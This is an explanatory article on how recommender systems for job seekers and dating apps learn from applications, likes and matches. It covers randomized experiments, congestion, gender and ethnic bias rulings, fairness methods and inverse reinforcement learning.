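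In March 2022, the employment service emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten recommended vacancies. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of five algorithms. Two were the original algorithms, and the other three were mixtures that kept the vacancies with the best hiring prospects and then sorted them by fit.

With the criteria-based algorithm, people clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies and applied for about 0.45%. The hire-based algorithm raised the click rate by 0.46 percentage points, and the middle mixture, which kept the half of the vacancies with the better hiring prospects, raised it by 0.64 points. The application rate rose by about 0.07 points with both, but the evidence for these increases was weak. The researchers take the results as a sign that job seekers respond best when a system considers both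 fit and hiring prospects. But the mixture's lead over the hire-based algorithm could be due to chance.

They then built new algorithms and tested six in June 2023. Of the 150,000 people invited, 30,973 took part. One new algorithm predicted applications. Another, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also used job seekers' stated criteria and the predicted chance of an application. The table shows differences from the criteria-based algorithm in percentage points. The last column gives the estimated value of the recommendations as a share of the highest value possible under the model.

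| What the algorithm uses | Clicks | Applications | Share of highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | – | – | 24% |
| Hires, with the neural network from 2022 | +0.75 | +0.09 (could be chance) | 63% |
| Hires, with a standard method called gradient boosting | +1.00 | +0.22 | 61% |
| Applications | +1.28 | +0.38 | 83% |
| Hires, criteria and predicted applications (Vadore.2) | +1.17 | +0.29 | 91% |
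| Vadore.2 mixed with the criteria-based ranking | +1.14 | +0.22 | 73% |

The algorithm trained on applications got the most clicks and applications, but Vadore.2 came closest to the highest attainable value. The paper describes the gap between ranking by applications and ranking by welfare as "positive but quantitatively modest". Ranking by applications loses about 17% of the attainable value, while a fixed formula based on the criteria people stated at registration loses about 76%. Applications are therefore an imperfect but useful guide for this employment service.

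Simple rankings do fairly well partly because people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. When applications are this rare, most people who apply have had an unusually strong taste shock, and their average surplus is almost the same for every vacancy. The value of a vacancy is then very close to s times its expected hires. In the invented example, where most people apply, average surplus differs much more between vacancies. The researchers warn that simple rankings could fall much further short on platforms where recommendations strongly affect applications. The calculation also depends on the shape of the taste shock's distribution, which the experiments do not establish.

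The last column is less certain than the click rates. The estimated hiring rate was about one per 10,000 recommendations, which implies about 30 hires among the roughly 310,000 vacancies shown. The researchers also built their benchmark from the scores of the algorithms they were comparing, and Vadore.2's score was the main predictor of whether an application succeeded. Vadore.2 therefore comes close to the benchmark partly because the benchmark depends on its score. Differences in hires were mostly too small to detect, so the experiments don't show that better recommendations got more people into work.

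The evidence that applications reflect both fit and prospects is stronger. The team had assigned the algorithms at random, which let them estimate how fit and prospects each affect applications. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 6% increased applications by about as much as raising the fit score by 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform that treats applications purely as evidence of what people like would mistake much of this response to prospects for a preference about the jobs themselves.

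### When job seekers misjudge their chances

The model assumes that people know their chance of getting each job. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, show that people can be badly wrong about their chance of finding work. In October 2023, they surveyed 52,465 French job seekers and used an algorithm trained on earlier surveys to divide them into 17,073 "pessimists" and 35,392 "optimists". In the control group, pessimists put their chance of finding a job within three months at 15.8% on average, slightly below the 18.8% who found one. Optimists put theirs at 59.0%, far above the 31.0% who found one.

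People also appear to overestimate the chance that an application will lead to an offer. For applications in their preferred occupation, pessimists put that chance at 20.5% and optimists put it at 30.9%. The data behind *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* include 207,544 applications and 8,830 recorded hires from five weeks in 2019, or about one hire for every 24 applications (4%). The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because some offers don't lead to hires and the records miss some hires.

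Such errors change how often a job seeker applies, even when her tastes stay the same. In the earlier example, if she knows that her chance of getting job A is 5%, she applies 82% of the time. If she wrongly thinks it is 30%, she applies 96% of the time. If she thinks her chance of getting job B is 5% when it is 30%, she applies 24% of the time instead of 62%. A system that learned only from her applications would overestimate how much she likes A and underestimate how much she likes B.

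The number of applications doesn't show who is discouraged. Pessimists submitted slightly more applications than optimists (an average of 1.39 compared with 1.22), although they searched for about two hours less per week. Low expectations may make people more willing to apply for jobs they would otherwise skip. In the model, this would happen because expecting little from further search lowers v, which lowers the standard a job has to meet.

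Crépon and colleagues also randomly assigned advice. Some job seekers got a list of four alternative occupations. Some pessimists instead got a motivational message that said half of job seekers search for at least ten hours a week and encouraged them to aim for better-paid jobs. If a pessimist's minimum acceptable wage was below the median for similar people, the message included that median.

Among optimists who already used the employment service's website to apply for jobs, the list raised applications for posted vacancies by 11%, and by 21% in the suggested occupations. But optimists as a whole were no more likely to find work. The list had no clear effect on pessimists' applications for posted vacancies, although it nearly doubled the number they sent directly to firms without a posted vacancy. Weak evidence also suggested that more pessimists found work.

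The motivational message did not change the number of applications, but it raised the share of pessimists who started a job within 12 months by 2.2 percentage points, from about 41%. The margin of error was about two points. In a follow-up survey, pessimists who had received the message reported searching 0.9 hours more per week and asked for 1.9% higher pay. Those whose own minimum wage had been below the median sent more of their applications to jobs that paid at least that minimum. Only about a quarter of participants gave usable answers to the survey, but the employment results come from administrative records for everyone.

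A platform that judged advice by the number of applications for posted vacancies would therefore have chosen the list for optimists over the message for pessimists, although only the message clearly helped people find work. The effect on pay also shows that job seekers' stated criteria aren't fixed. The lowest wage a job seeker says she will accept may partly reflect what she thinks people like her can expect, so a system that treats it as a fixed preference may keep showing her badly paid jobs.

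### Congestion

A vacancy usually has room for one person, but nothing in the French model stops a recommender from sending everyone to the same one. Job B was worth 0.292 to a job seeker who had a 30% chance of getting it. Suppose a platform recommends B to 100 similar people who believe they have that chance, and 62 apply. Their average chance is then at most 1 in 62, or 1.6%. With an application cost of 0.1, their expected gain falls from 0.47 to −0.07 each, so on average they would have done better not to apply. This problem is called congestion, and it can arise even though each recommendation may look sensible on its own.

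A platform can reduce congestion by assigning vacancies jointly. Consider two job seekers, each of whom is sure to get a job if nobody else applies:

| | Value of the bakery job | Value of the hotel job |
|---|---|---|
| Amina | 10 | 9 |
| Louis | 8 | 2 |

Both prefer the bakery. If both apply there and the baker picks one at random, the expected total value is (10 + 8)/2 = 9. If the platform instead sends Amina to the hotel and Louis to the bakery, the total is 17. After an ordinary recommender has scored each person with each vacancy, optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets to maximize total value, can make the same trade-off for thousands of people and vacancies.

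A public employment service might give one job seeker, Amina, a slightly worse recommendation so that another, Louis, gets a much better one. They might reasonably expect the service to consider them both, but Amina could object if it had promised to recommend the best job for her. To make this trade-off, the service also needs to know how strongly people prefer one job to another, which it can only estimate.

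A recommender can't fully predict congestion from past data. The French hire-based algorithm uses the number of applications a vacancy has already received, so it can learn that crowded vacancies are harder to get. But that number excludes the applications the algorithm's own recommendations will cause. The 2023 experiment may have caused little congestion because it involved about 31,000 people in a region that had around 610,000 active job seekers in a typical week of 2019. If every job seeker in the region used the system, the hiring probabilities it had learned might no longer hold.

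Congestion also complicates randomized tests. Suppose employers will fill 100 jobs whatever the platform does. The platform gives better recommendations to half of its job seekers, who get 60 of the jobs, while the other half get 40. The test shows 50% more hires with the new system, but giving it to everybody would still produce only 100 hires. Some of the people helped by the motivational message may likewise have taken jobs that others would have got. Society would gain only if the message also led to more or better matches overall.

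### How gender patterns enter recommendations

Suppose men and women are equally likely to want an engineering job, but women expect employers to discriminate against them. Using the numbers for job B, men who expect a 30% chance of getting the job apply 62% of the time, while women who expect a 5% chance apply 24% of the time. A recommender trained on applications will infer that women are less interested in engineering. If the women's expectations are correct, a recommender trained on hires will learn a similar pattern from employers' decisions. Even the welfare formula would favour other jobs for women, since an application that is likely to fail has little value. Each recommendation may be good advice for the woman who receives it, but together they help keep women out of engineering.

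Deleting gender from the data wouldn't necessarily remove the pattern, because a person's previous occupation, preferred hours and past clicks can still indicate it. The French hire-based algorithm uses sex and whether a person has children as inputs, which may improve its predictions but makes it easier for the model to learn employers' habits.

Expectations may also differ by gender. In the survey by Crépon and colleagues, 67% of pessimists were women, compared with 61% of optimists. The difference is modest and the survey doesn't show its cause, but it is a reason not to assume that every gender gap in applications reflects a difference in what men and women want.

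An audit can test how a platform uses gender while holding everything else constant. Zhang and Kuhn created pairs of fictitious job seekers, identical except for gender, on four Chinese job boards. The jobs recommended only to the women paid somewhat less on average and asked for less experience, and their advertisements used more stereotypically feminine language. Zhang and Kuhn concluded that most of the gap came from software that used the stated gender directly, and that learning from users' and recruiters' behaviour contributed little. On those boards, removing gender as an input might have narrowed the gap considerably. But fictitious profiles can't show how much the recommendations would differ for real men and women whose clicks have differed for years.

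### Job advertisements on Facebook

Advertising systems can create a gap between men and women without using gender data. An employer pays for an advertisement, and the platform decides which eligible users will see it, often based on who is likely to click. Suppose an employer buys 1,000 impressions for a mechanic's job, and the platform can choose from 1,000 men, of whom 10% would click, and 1,000 women, of whom 6% would. If the software can distinguish the two groups by their browsing and is designed to maximize clicks, it will show all 1,000 impressions to men, even though the difference in click rates is moderate. The platform then gets no new data on women who might have been interested.

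The campaign group Global Witness noticed a gender gap in Facebook's job advertisements in the UK in 2021 and asked the company to explain it. Facebook did not, and the group complained to regulators. It later tested the system in other countries. According to the American broadcaster KVIA, Facebook showed mechanic job advertisements mainly to men and preschool teacher job advertisements mainly to women, and Global Witness reported similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the UK and South Africa.

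These tests show who saw the advertisements, but not why. Men and women may have clicked at different rates, or other advertisers may have paid more to reach one group. European equality law can cover both cases, because it distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) explains in its guidance for employers that an algorithm discriminates directly if it selects by a protected characteristic such as sex. It discriminates indirectly if it uses a criterion that seems harmless, such as the likelihood of a click, but puts one sex at a disadvantage.

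MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that on 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements to Dutch users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights organisation, had brought the case with Global Witness. According to KVIA, the institute ruled that Meta had failed to show that its system did not discriminate, and said the company must revise it. The decision didn't depend on a full explanation of how the algorithm works, which matters because outsiders can count who sees an advertisement, but only Meta can examine the model and its training data.

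The French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found indirect discrimination based on sex because the system treated users differently according to their gender. Global Witness had brought this case with the French groups Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Meta rejected the decision.

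More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily satisfy either body. In the mechanic example, the software correctly predicts that men are more likely to click, and following that prediction excludes women. The platform could instead limit the difference between the groups. If it showed 500 of the 1,000 impressions to women, it would get about 80 clicks instead of 100, but 30 of those would come from women who would otherwise not have seen the job.

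## What do likes and matches reveal on a dating platform?

On a dating app, as on a job board, the other side can refuse. Dating apps therefore use reciprocal recommendation, in which both sides must accept. The system has to predict two choices for each suggestion, and the chance of a match is their product:

P(match) = P(A likes B) × P(B accepts A, if A likes B)

Suppose Anna has a 60% chance of liking Ben, who has a 5% chance of accepting her. She has a 30% chance of liking Carl, who has a 30% chance of accepting her. A system that ranked by Anna's taste alone would put Ben first, but the chance of a match is 3% with Ben and 9% with Carl.

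### Combining two people's preferences

Multiplication is only one way to combine the two predictions. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, lists several kinds of average that reciprocal recommenders have used. They don't all agree about Anna:

| Method | Ben (0.6 and 0.05) | Carl (0.3 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.325 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 | 0.30 |

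The arithmetic mean still puts Ben first, because Anna's interest makes up for his lack of interest. The geometric mean is the square root of the product, so it gives the same order as the product. Tomita says that platforms like such formulas for their simplicity, but that their performance depends on the scale of the predictions. For example, if a model predicted double everyone's true chance of accepting Anna, the order by product would stay the same, but the order by arithmetic or harmonic mean could change.

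Taking both users' preferences into account can greatly increase the number of matches. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, simulated recommendations for 200 men and 200 women from a Japanese dating platform, using preferences they had estimated from likes and refusals. Ranking candidates by each user's own predicted preferences led to about 60 expected matches, while ranking them by the product of both users' predicted preferences led to about 106.

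Hinge says it introduced a deep-learning system in 2025 that predicts both whom a user might like and who is likely to like them back. The system combines these predictions with users' stated preferences, and shows two people to each other only if each meets the other's "dealbreakers". Hinge's account includes no figures on matches or dates, so it doesn't show how well the system works. Apps rely on predictions to different degrees. According to *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024), Tinder ranks people with a matching algorithm, while Happn ranks them by proximity.

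### What a like measures

Hinge advises users not to send too many likes, because the system then can't identify their preferences. A user who likes 95 of 100 profiles reveals little about those 95 people except that she didn't pass them over. Hinge also warns that if a user skips a profile too quickly, the system may infer that the person shown and similar people are unsuitable. But the user may have skipped the profile only because the first photo was bad.

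A like can also depend on whether the user expects to be liked back. If Anna thinks Ben will reject her, she may pass on his profile even though she finds him attractive. Researchers call this strategic shading. A system that learned from her likes would then underestimate her interest in him.

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *What makes you click?*, used records from an online dating service to test for shading, where users pass over people they find attractive because they expect to be rejected. The records showed whether users contacted somebody after viewing that person's profile. The researchers found no evidence of such strategic behavior, which supports treating a first message as a sign of attraction. *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets* (2018) also cites several studies in which people tended to pursue the most attractive partners, even though those partners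 presumably had plenty of other offers.

But shading may depend on how much people lose when they are refused. In the job model, an attempt was worthwhile if the extra value was at least the cost of trying divided by the chance of success. With a 5% chance, the extra value must be at least 0.02 if a message costs 0.001, but 2 if it costs 0.1. People who lose almost nothing by writing to a stranger have little reason to hold back. They have more reason if they have to pay for each message, can send only a few likes a day or find rejection painful.

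Bojd and Yoganarasimhan (2021) found evidence of shading in a live dating game on a mobile app. The game put four men and four women together, asked them to rank one another, and used the rankings to form pairs. Users with higher popularity ratings received worse rankings during the game but more messages after it. This pattern is hard to explain if the rankings measured only attraction. The researchers attribute it to players' fear that a popular partner would reject them after the match.

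*Your Preference or Mine?* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) describes an experiment in which a dating platform randomly varied whether recommendations reflected the user's own preferences, the other person's, or both. Users actively approached people who might prefer them. A like may therefore partly reflect the user's expectation of being liked back, though people may also find someone more attractive once they believe the interest is mutual.

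The research doesn't show how much shading there is on today's apps, but it suggests that engineers can't assume the amount is the same on an app with free, unlimited likes as on one where each approach costs money.

### From a like to a relationship

A dating platform can measure success by counting likes, messages, matches or dates, and these counts differ greatly. In *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems*, Çeldir (2023) analysed records from a major South Korean dating platform. The platform sent every user two "cards" a day, each showing one person's photo, age and area. A user could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message. If the recipient accepted the message, the two could chat.

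| | Cards shown to men | Cards shown to women |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards | 18.3 million | 4.1 million |
| Share opened | 30.0% | 8.4% |
| Share of opened cards that led to a message | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| Share of messages that the recipient accepted | 9.2% | 40.6% |
| Cards per match | About 460 | About 1,700 |

These figures imply about 42,500 matches, 94% of which began with a man's message. The difference in acceptance rates shows why accepting a message can't be assumed to mean the same level of interest for men and women. Men on this platform accepted 40.6% of the messages they received. There were about five men for every woman, so women received far more messages and could be more selective.

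Even a match only allowed two people to chat. Breeze, a Dutch app, gets closer to the outcome many users want. It has no chat function, and two people who match go straight to arranging a date at a partner bar or restaurant. But a record of the date still doesn't show whether they wanted a second one.

Dating platforms rarely observe lasting relationships, because couples who meet on an app have little reason to keep using it. A user who stops logging in may have found a partner, given up or switched to a competitor. If engineers treated every departure as a failure, they would count recommendations that led to lasting relationships as failures too.

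### Predicting attraction between two people

Predicting who will be popular is easier than predicting which two people will suit each other. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested this in two speed-dating studies. Participants answered more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences, then went on four-minute dates. A machine-learning model using their answers explained 4% to 18% of the differences in how much people desired others in general, and 7% to 27% of the differences in how much others desired them. It explained none of the remaining attraction between particular pairs, which is what people usually mean by compatibility.

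Those models had only questionnaires, whereas a platform has records of behaviour. Çeldir's model used past interactions as well as profiles, and seems much more successful. It had an AUC of 0.83 for predicting women's decisions to send a message. This means that the model has an 83% chance of scoring a randomly chosen card that led to a message higher than one that didn't.

However, a model can have a high AUC without predicting compatibility. Suppose an app shows two men to 100 women each, and 50 women like the first man while five like the second. A model that always gives the first man the higher score, using no information about the women, has an AUC of 0.78. In Çeldir's tests, adding comparisons between the two people in each pair, such as their age difference or whether they shared a religion, raised the AUC by at most 0.02 for any decision. The model may have learned something about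 compatibility from past interactions, but the test doesn't separate this from general popularity or from some users' habit of liking more people.

Broad patterns are more predictable. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* used a theoretical model to predict who would pair up. The model's predictions largely agreed with how similar partners' characteristics were on the dating site.

### Popular users on the South Korean platform

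Çeldir mainly asked whether the platform favoured popular users, and whether this helped or harmed everyone else. He published the study with Soo-Haeng Cho and Elina Hwang as *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (2024). It covers about 240,000 users over 15 months according to the dissertation, or three months according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023).

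Users rated the people on their cards from 1 to 5. Each additional point in a person's average rating was associated with 64% more appearances on other people's cards, after adjustment for gender, age, region and several other characteristics. The adjustment left out users' activity, so part of the gap could be because popular people used the app more. Popular users were also harder to match with. Popular women accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for less popular women.

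The team built a theoretical model in three stages to examine why a platform might still favour popular users:

1. The platform decides how often to show men women from a popular group and from a less popular group of the same size.
2. Each man decides whether to pay to message the women he sees.
3. Each woman decides which messages to accept.

The full model also includes women's messages to men. A man sends a message if

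(chance that she accepts) × (q + u) ≥ θ + r

The man's personal taste for the woman is u, a random number between 0 and 1, and q is the extra value that every man places on a popular woman. His best alternative, such as staying single or meeting somebody elsewhere, is worth θ, and r is what he loses by sending the message. Utility in this model means actual benefit, and users' choices follow from it.

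Popular women have better alternatives, so they are choosier. In the model, all women also become choosier as they receive more messages. Leaving this congestion aside, the formulas give these results when q is 0.4 and r is 0.05:

| | Less popular women | Popular women, slightly choosier | Popular women, much choosier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she accepts a message | 50% | 46% | 30% |
| Chance that a man sends one | 20% | 36% | 22% |
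| Chance of a match each time the platform shows her | 10% | 17% | 7% |

If popular women are slightly choosier than other women and the platform shows both groups equally, 100 recommendations lead to about 28 messages and 13 matches. If the platform shows only popular women, 100 recommendations lead to about 36 messages and 17 matches. Equal exposure can therefore reduce both revenue and matches.

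If popular women are much choosier, the two aims conflict, because showing these women still brings slightly more messages, which the platform charges for, but fewer matches. Congestion limits how often either kind of platform should show popular women, because showing one to more men fills her inbox and makes her less likely to accept any one of them.

### What equal exposure cost in the simulation

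The team then used their predictions of users' decisions to simulate three versions of the platform. One chose the cards most likely to lead to a message, one chose those most likely to lead to a match, and one chose cards at random. These are the combined results for men and women:

| Aim | Messages | Matches | Popular women's share of women shown | Popular men's share of men shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
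| Revenue | 661,000 | 126,000 | 69% | 68% |
| Matches | 551,000 | 157,000 | 52% | 66% |
| Equal chances (random cards) | 279,000 | 52,000 | 45% | 43% |

Random cards produced only a third as many matches as the version designed to produce matches. Çeldir concludes that some bias against unpopular users can increase both revenue and users' chances of finding a partner.

Random recommendations equalise exposure, but they also ignore everything the platform knows about who might like whom, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the loss comes from equality itself. The results for women suggest that equal exposure alone may cause a much smaller loss. When the platform aimed for matches, popular women's share was only seven percentage points higher than with random cards, yet men's messages led to about three times as many matches. A platform could also give the two groups equal exposure and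 still choose the most promising pairs within each group, but the team did not simulate this.

The simulation also draws each decision from a fixed estimated probability, so it doesn't appear to account for women becoming choosier as their inboxes fill, an effect the team's theory predicts. This omission would make concentrating attention on popular users look better than it is.

A platform's incentives may also change over time. In an extension of the model, people who match leave, but a high match rate attracts new users. A growing platform therefore has a reason to encourage matches even if its goal is revenue. Once there are few new users to attract, it gains more by encouraging messages, and its recommendations favour popular people more strongly.

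### Sharing attention more evenly

A field experiment in Taiwan suggests that a dating platform can reduce inequality in recommendations while increasing matches. In *Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two‐Sided Matching*, Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2023) used a matching model from economics to modify existing algorithms and tested the result on a dating platform's mobile app. Their recommender distributed recommendations more equally than the competing algorithms, predicted behaviour more accurately and led to substantially more matched couples.

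This doesn't contradict the Korean simulation, because the Taiwanese system accounted for both compatibility and congestion instead of choosing people at random. An earlier draft from the same project, Chen, Hsieh and Lin (2019), reports that the new recommender's hit rate was 19 times that of a simple profile-based method. That figure doesn't come from the field experiment, which is better evidence of what happens when real users see the recommendations.

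Tomita and Yokoyama describe one way to use such a matching model. The score for man i and woman j is

score = exp((pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ) / 2β) × Xᵢ × Yⱼ

The two probabilities are each person's chance of liking the other, and β sets how strongly they affect the score. X and Y are measures of availability, which the algorithm calculates so that nobody's scores add up to more than 1. To find a woman's availability, it multiplies the exponential term by Xᵢ for each man and adds up the results. If the total is S, her availability is the positive solution of

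Y² + S × Y = 1

A woman with a total of 1.5 has an availability of 0.5. A woman in greater demand, with a total of 9.9, has an availability of only 0.1. The system can still recommend her to a man who suits her unusually well, but it will recommend her less often to everybody else. In the simulation with Japanese data, this version led to about 103 matches, slightly fewer than the simple product, so it doesn't always beat simpler rankings.

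A platform can reduce congestion in inboxes and still treat users unfairly. *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2024) and Tomita and Yokoyama's longer 2026 paper use a standard of fairness from economics, envy-freeness. Roughly, one user envies another if she would expect more matches with the other's places in people's recommendation lists. The standard allows some users to get more matches because more people like them, but the platform shouldn't add to their advantage by giving them places that would bring another user more matches than her own places do.

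To get close to this standard, the method maximizes the product of users' expected matches instead of their sum. Suppose one plan gives one woman nine matches and another woman one, while a second plan gives them five and four. The first plan has the larger sum (10 compared with 9), but the second has the larger product (20 compared with 9).

On the Japanese data, maximizing the sum produced about 111 expected matches and 765 cases of one user envying another. Maximizing the product cut the cases of envy to 45, but it also lowered expected matches by 19%, to about 90. These results come from simulations with 400 people who had been unusually active with one another, and the new lists didn't affect anyone's actual choices. But the simulations give a clearer estimate than random cards do of how many matches are lost by making recommendations fairer, because both methods use the same predictions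 about who likes whom.

Tomita's *MODE* objects that a system that puts too much weight on spreading attention may give the person reading the list poor suggestions for other people's benefit, much as a job platform might send Amina to the hotel so that Louis can have the bakery. MODE instead looks for a set of lists in which each person's list gives them the most expected matches, given everyone else's lists. In Tomita's experiments, this also produced more expected matches overall than the competing methods. The results come from synthetic data and past records, so they don't show whether users would be more satisfied.

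### How ethnic patterns enter recommendations

Multiplying two people's preferences strengthens any ethnic pattern in them. Suppose an app's users belong to two ethnic groups, and everyone has a 30% chance of liking somebody from their own group and a 20% chance of liking somebody from the other. The chance of a match is then 9% within a group and 4% between groups, so a ratio of 1.5 in likes becomes 2.25 in matches.

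If the app shows people in proportion to these chances, white people will make up 90% of the profiles that white users see and 64% of those that non-white users see. Non-white people make up 20% of users but get about 15% of the exposure, so each appears about 28% less often than a white user, even though both groups favour their own equally. Non-white users then have fewer chances to receive likes, and the app gets less data about who would like them.

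As with gender on job boards, this can happen even if the app doesn't know anyone's ethnicity, because a model can learn the pattern from likes alone. It may then apply the pattern to users who never asked for it. Hinge lets users state a preference about ethnicity, which is different from having a system infer one from their behavior and that of similar users.

When Breeze surveyed its users, some said that their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity, and the company suspected that its algorithm was showing non-white people less often. Breeze gives each user only a handful of suggestions a day, so every place on the list matters. The algorithm favours profiles with a high "match percentage", the estimated chance that two people will like each other. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could change the algorithm.

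In September 2023, the Institute found no direct discrimination, because the algorithm used profile texts and likes but had no access to users' photos or ethnicity data. It did find indirect discrimination, because an apparently neutral method put non-white users at a disadvantage. Dutch law allows individuals to choose whom they date, but it prohibits companies from discriminating in access to a service. The Institute interpreted access to include how well the service works for people who have already joined.

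The Institute concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent the effect. Breeze had also asked how far it could go in improving non-white users' chances, since European and Dutch law restrict measures that favour a disadvantaged group. The Institute replied that those restrictions didn't apply, because removing the disadvantage would make these users' position more equal without privileging them.

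The decision is advisory, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the Institute did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if a company has an objective justification, but Breeze had not offered one.

The Institute also didn't measure how often Breeze showed each group. It accepted the company's assumptions that its mostly white users tended to prefer white people and that the algorithm favoured likely matches. These assumptions make unequal exposure plausible, but the size of the effect depends on details that Breeze could not fully explain. In the example above, suppose the app always showed the most likely matches instead of choosing in proportion to their chances. If there were enough people in each group, white users would see only white people and non-white users only non-white people. Both groups would get equal exposure,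 so correcting only the amount of exposure would change nothing, although users would still have reason to complain about the lack of diversity.

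## How does this differ from inverse reinforcement learning?

People often choose things for what comes afterwards. Somebody who sends a like on a dating app wants a reply or a date, and a driver who turns onto a slip road wants to get to work. Most recommender models predict the next action without modelling the plan it belongs to. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for goals that would make a person's whole sequence of actions sensible.

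### Markov decision processes

IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process. The person or machine that acts is the agent, and the process has five parts:

- The states are the situations the agent can be in, such as having watched one episode of a series.
- The actions are what the agent can do in each state, such as watching the next episode or quitting.
- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another.
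- The reward function gives a number to each action in each state and stands for what the agent is pursuing.
- The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. If it is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81%.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include everything from the past that still matters, such as which episodes a viewer has already seen.

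Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour. They thought a solution could help machines learn skills from experts and scientists work out what a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing.

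They also identified the main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. Like utility in the logit model, an inferred reward describes what the agent's behaviour favours, which may differ from what benefits the agent.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real people take wrong turnings, so a useful method can't assume that every recorded action was the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this with a formula for the probability of a whole path. When each action has a predictable result, the formula is

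P(path i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ), where Rᵢ = θ · fᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the total reward along path i, and the sum runs over all possible paths. The list fᵢ contains the path's features, which for a car journey could be the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The method has to find θ, the list of weights on those features. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path 2.72 times as likely.

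Many probability distributions over routes match the drivers' average mileage on each type of road. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that it doesn't favour any route without evidence.

If there is only one step, each path is a single action, and its total reward is the reward of that option. The formula is then the logit choice model, with rewards in place of utilities. The logit model is therefore maximum-entropy IRL applied to a single decision that doesn't affect later ones.

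Ziebart and his co-authors tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Training repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how much the drivers would use each type of road and turn if the current weights were right.
2. Compare this with what the real drivers did.
3. Raise the weights of the features that the real drivers used more than expected, and lower the others.

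The team then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips not used in training, given each trip's start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Another IRL method reached 77.7%, so most of the improvement came from learning what drivers prefer rather than from this particular formula.

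### The two approaches compared

| | Typical recommender model | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clicks, viewings or ratings, often without the alternatives | Sequences of states and actions, usually with a model of what each action leads to |
| Whose goal is modelled | Nobody's directly; the model predicts users' actions, and the platform decides what they are worth | The agent whose actions are in the record |
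| Planning ahead | Usually none | The agent weighs later rewards against present ones |
| Pooling across users | One model learns from millions of users but gives each a different ranking | Often one reward function for one agent, or for a group that is assumed to share it |
| Use of the result | Ranking items | Explaining or imitating behaviour, and predicting it when conditions change |
| Test of success | Hidden choices in old data, then engagement in A/B tests | Similarity to the recorded behaviour, or to the true rewards in a simulation |

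The two approaches differ only in emphasis. The taxi test, for example, resembles an offline test of a recommender, because both check predictions against behaviour the model hasn't seen.

Pooling choices from different people is hard for IRL when their preferences vary. Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, which is reasonable if they all dislike hard turns and slow roads about equally. Film viewers' preferences differ much more, but a separate reward function for each viewer would have to be learned from very few choices.

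### Who is the agent?

Recommender systems also use reinforcement learning in a way that is easy to confuse with IRL. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set-up. The recommender is the agent, and its environment is the user or a log of past behaviour. The state is the user's history, an action is showing an item, and the reward depends on the user's response. Engineers normally decide how much a click or a purchase is worth.

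Such a system, like Kuaishou's OneRec, can learn to get rewarding responses without any model of what the user is pursuing. In IRL about users, by contrast, the user is the agent, her actions are to click, watch or leave, and the platform is part of her environment. The reward is unknown, and the analyst tries to infer it.

### A dull first episode

Suppose a series has a dull first episode, worth −1 to viewers, and an excellent second episode, worth 3. Never starting is worth 0, and quitting after the first episode adds 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching both episodes is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7. A viewer who plans ahead will therefore start the series despite the first episode.

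Real viewers are less predictable. For decisions made one after another, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, writes the maximum-entropy model as two formulas:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × average of log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the value of the states it leads to. Here r is the immediate reward, β is the discount factor, and the average is over the possible next states s′. Each sum is over the actions available in the relevant state. If β is 0, Q equals the immediate reward, and the second formula reduces to the logit model.

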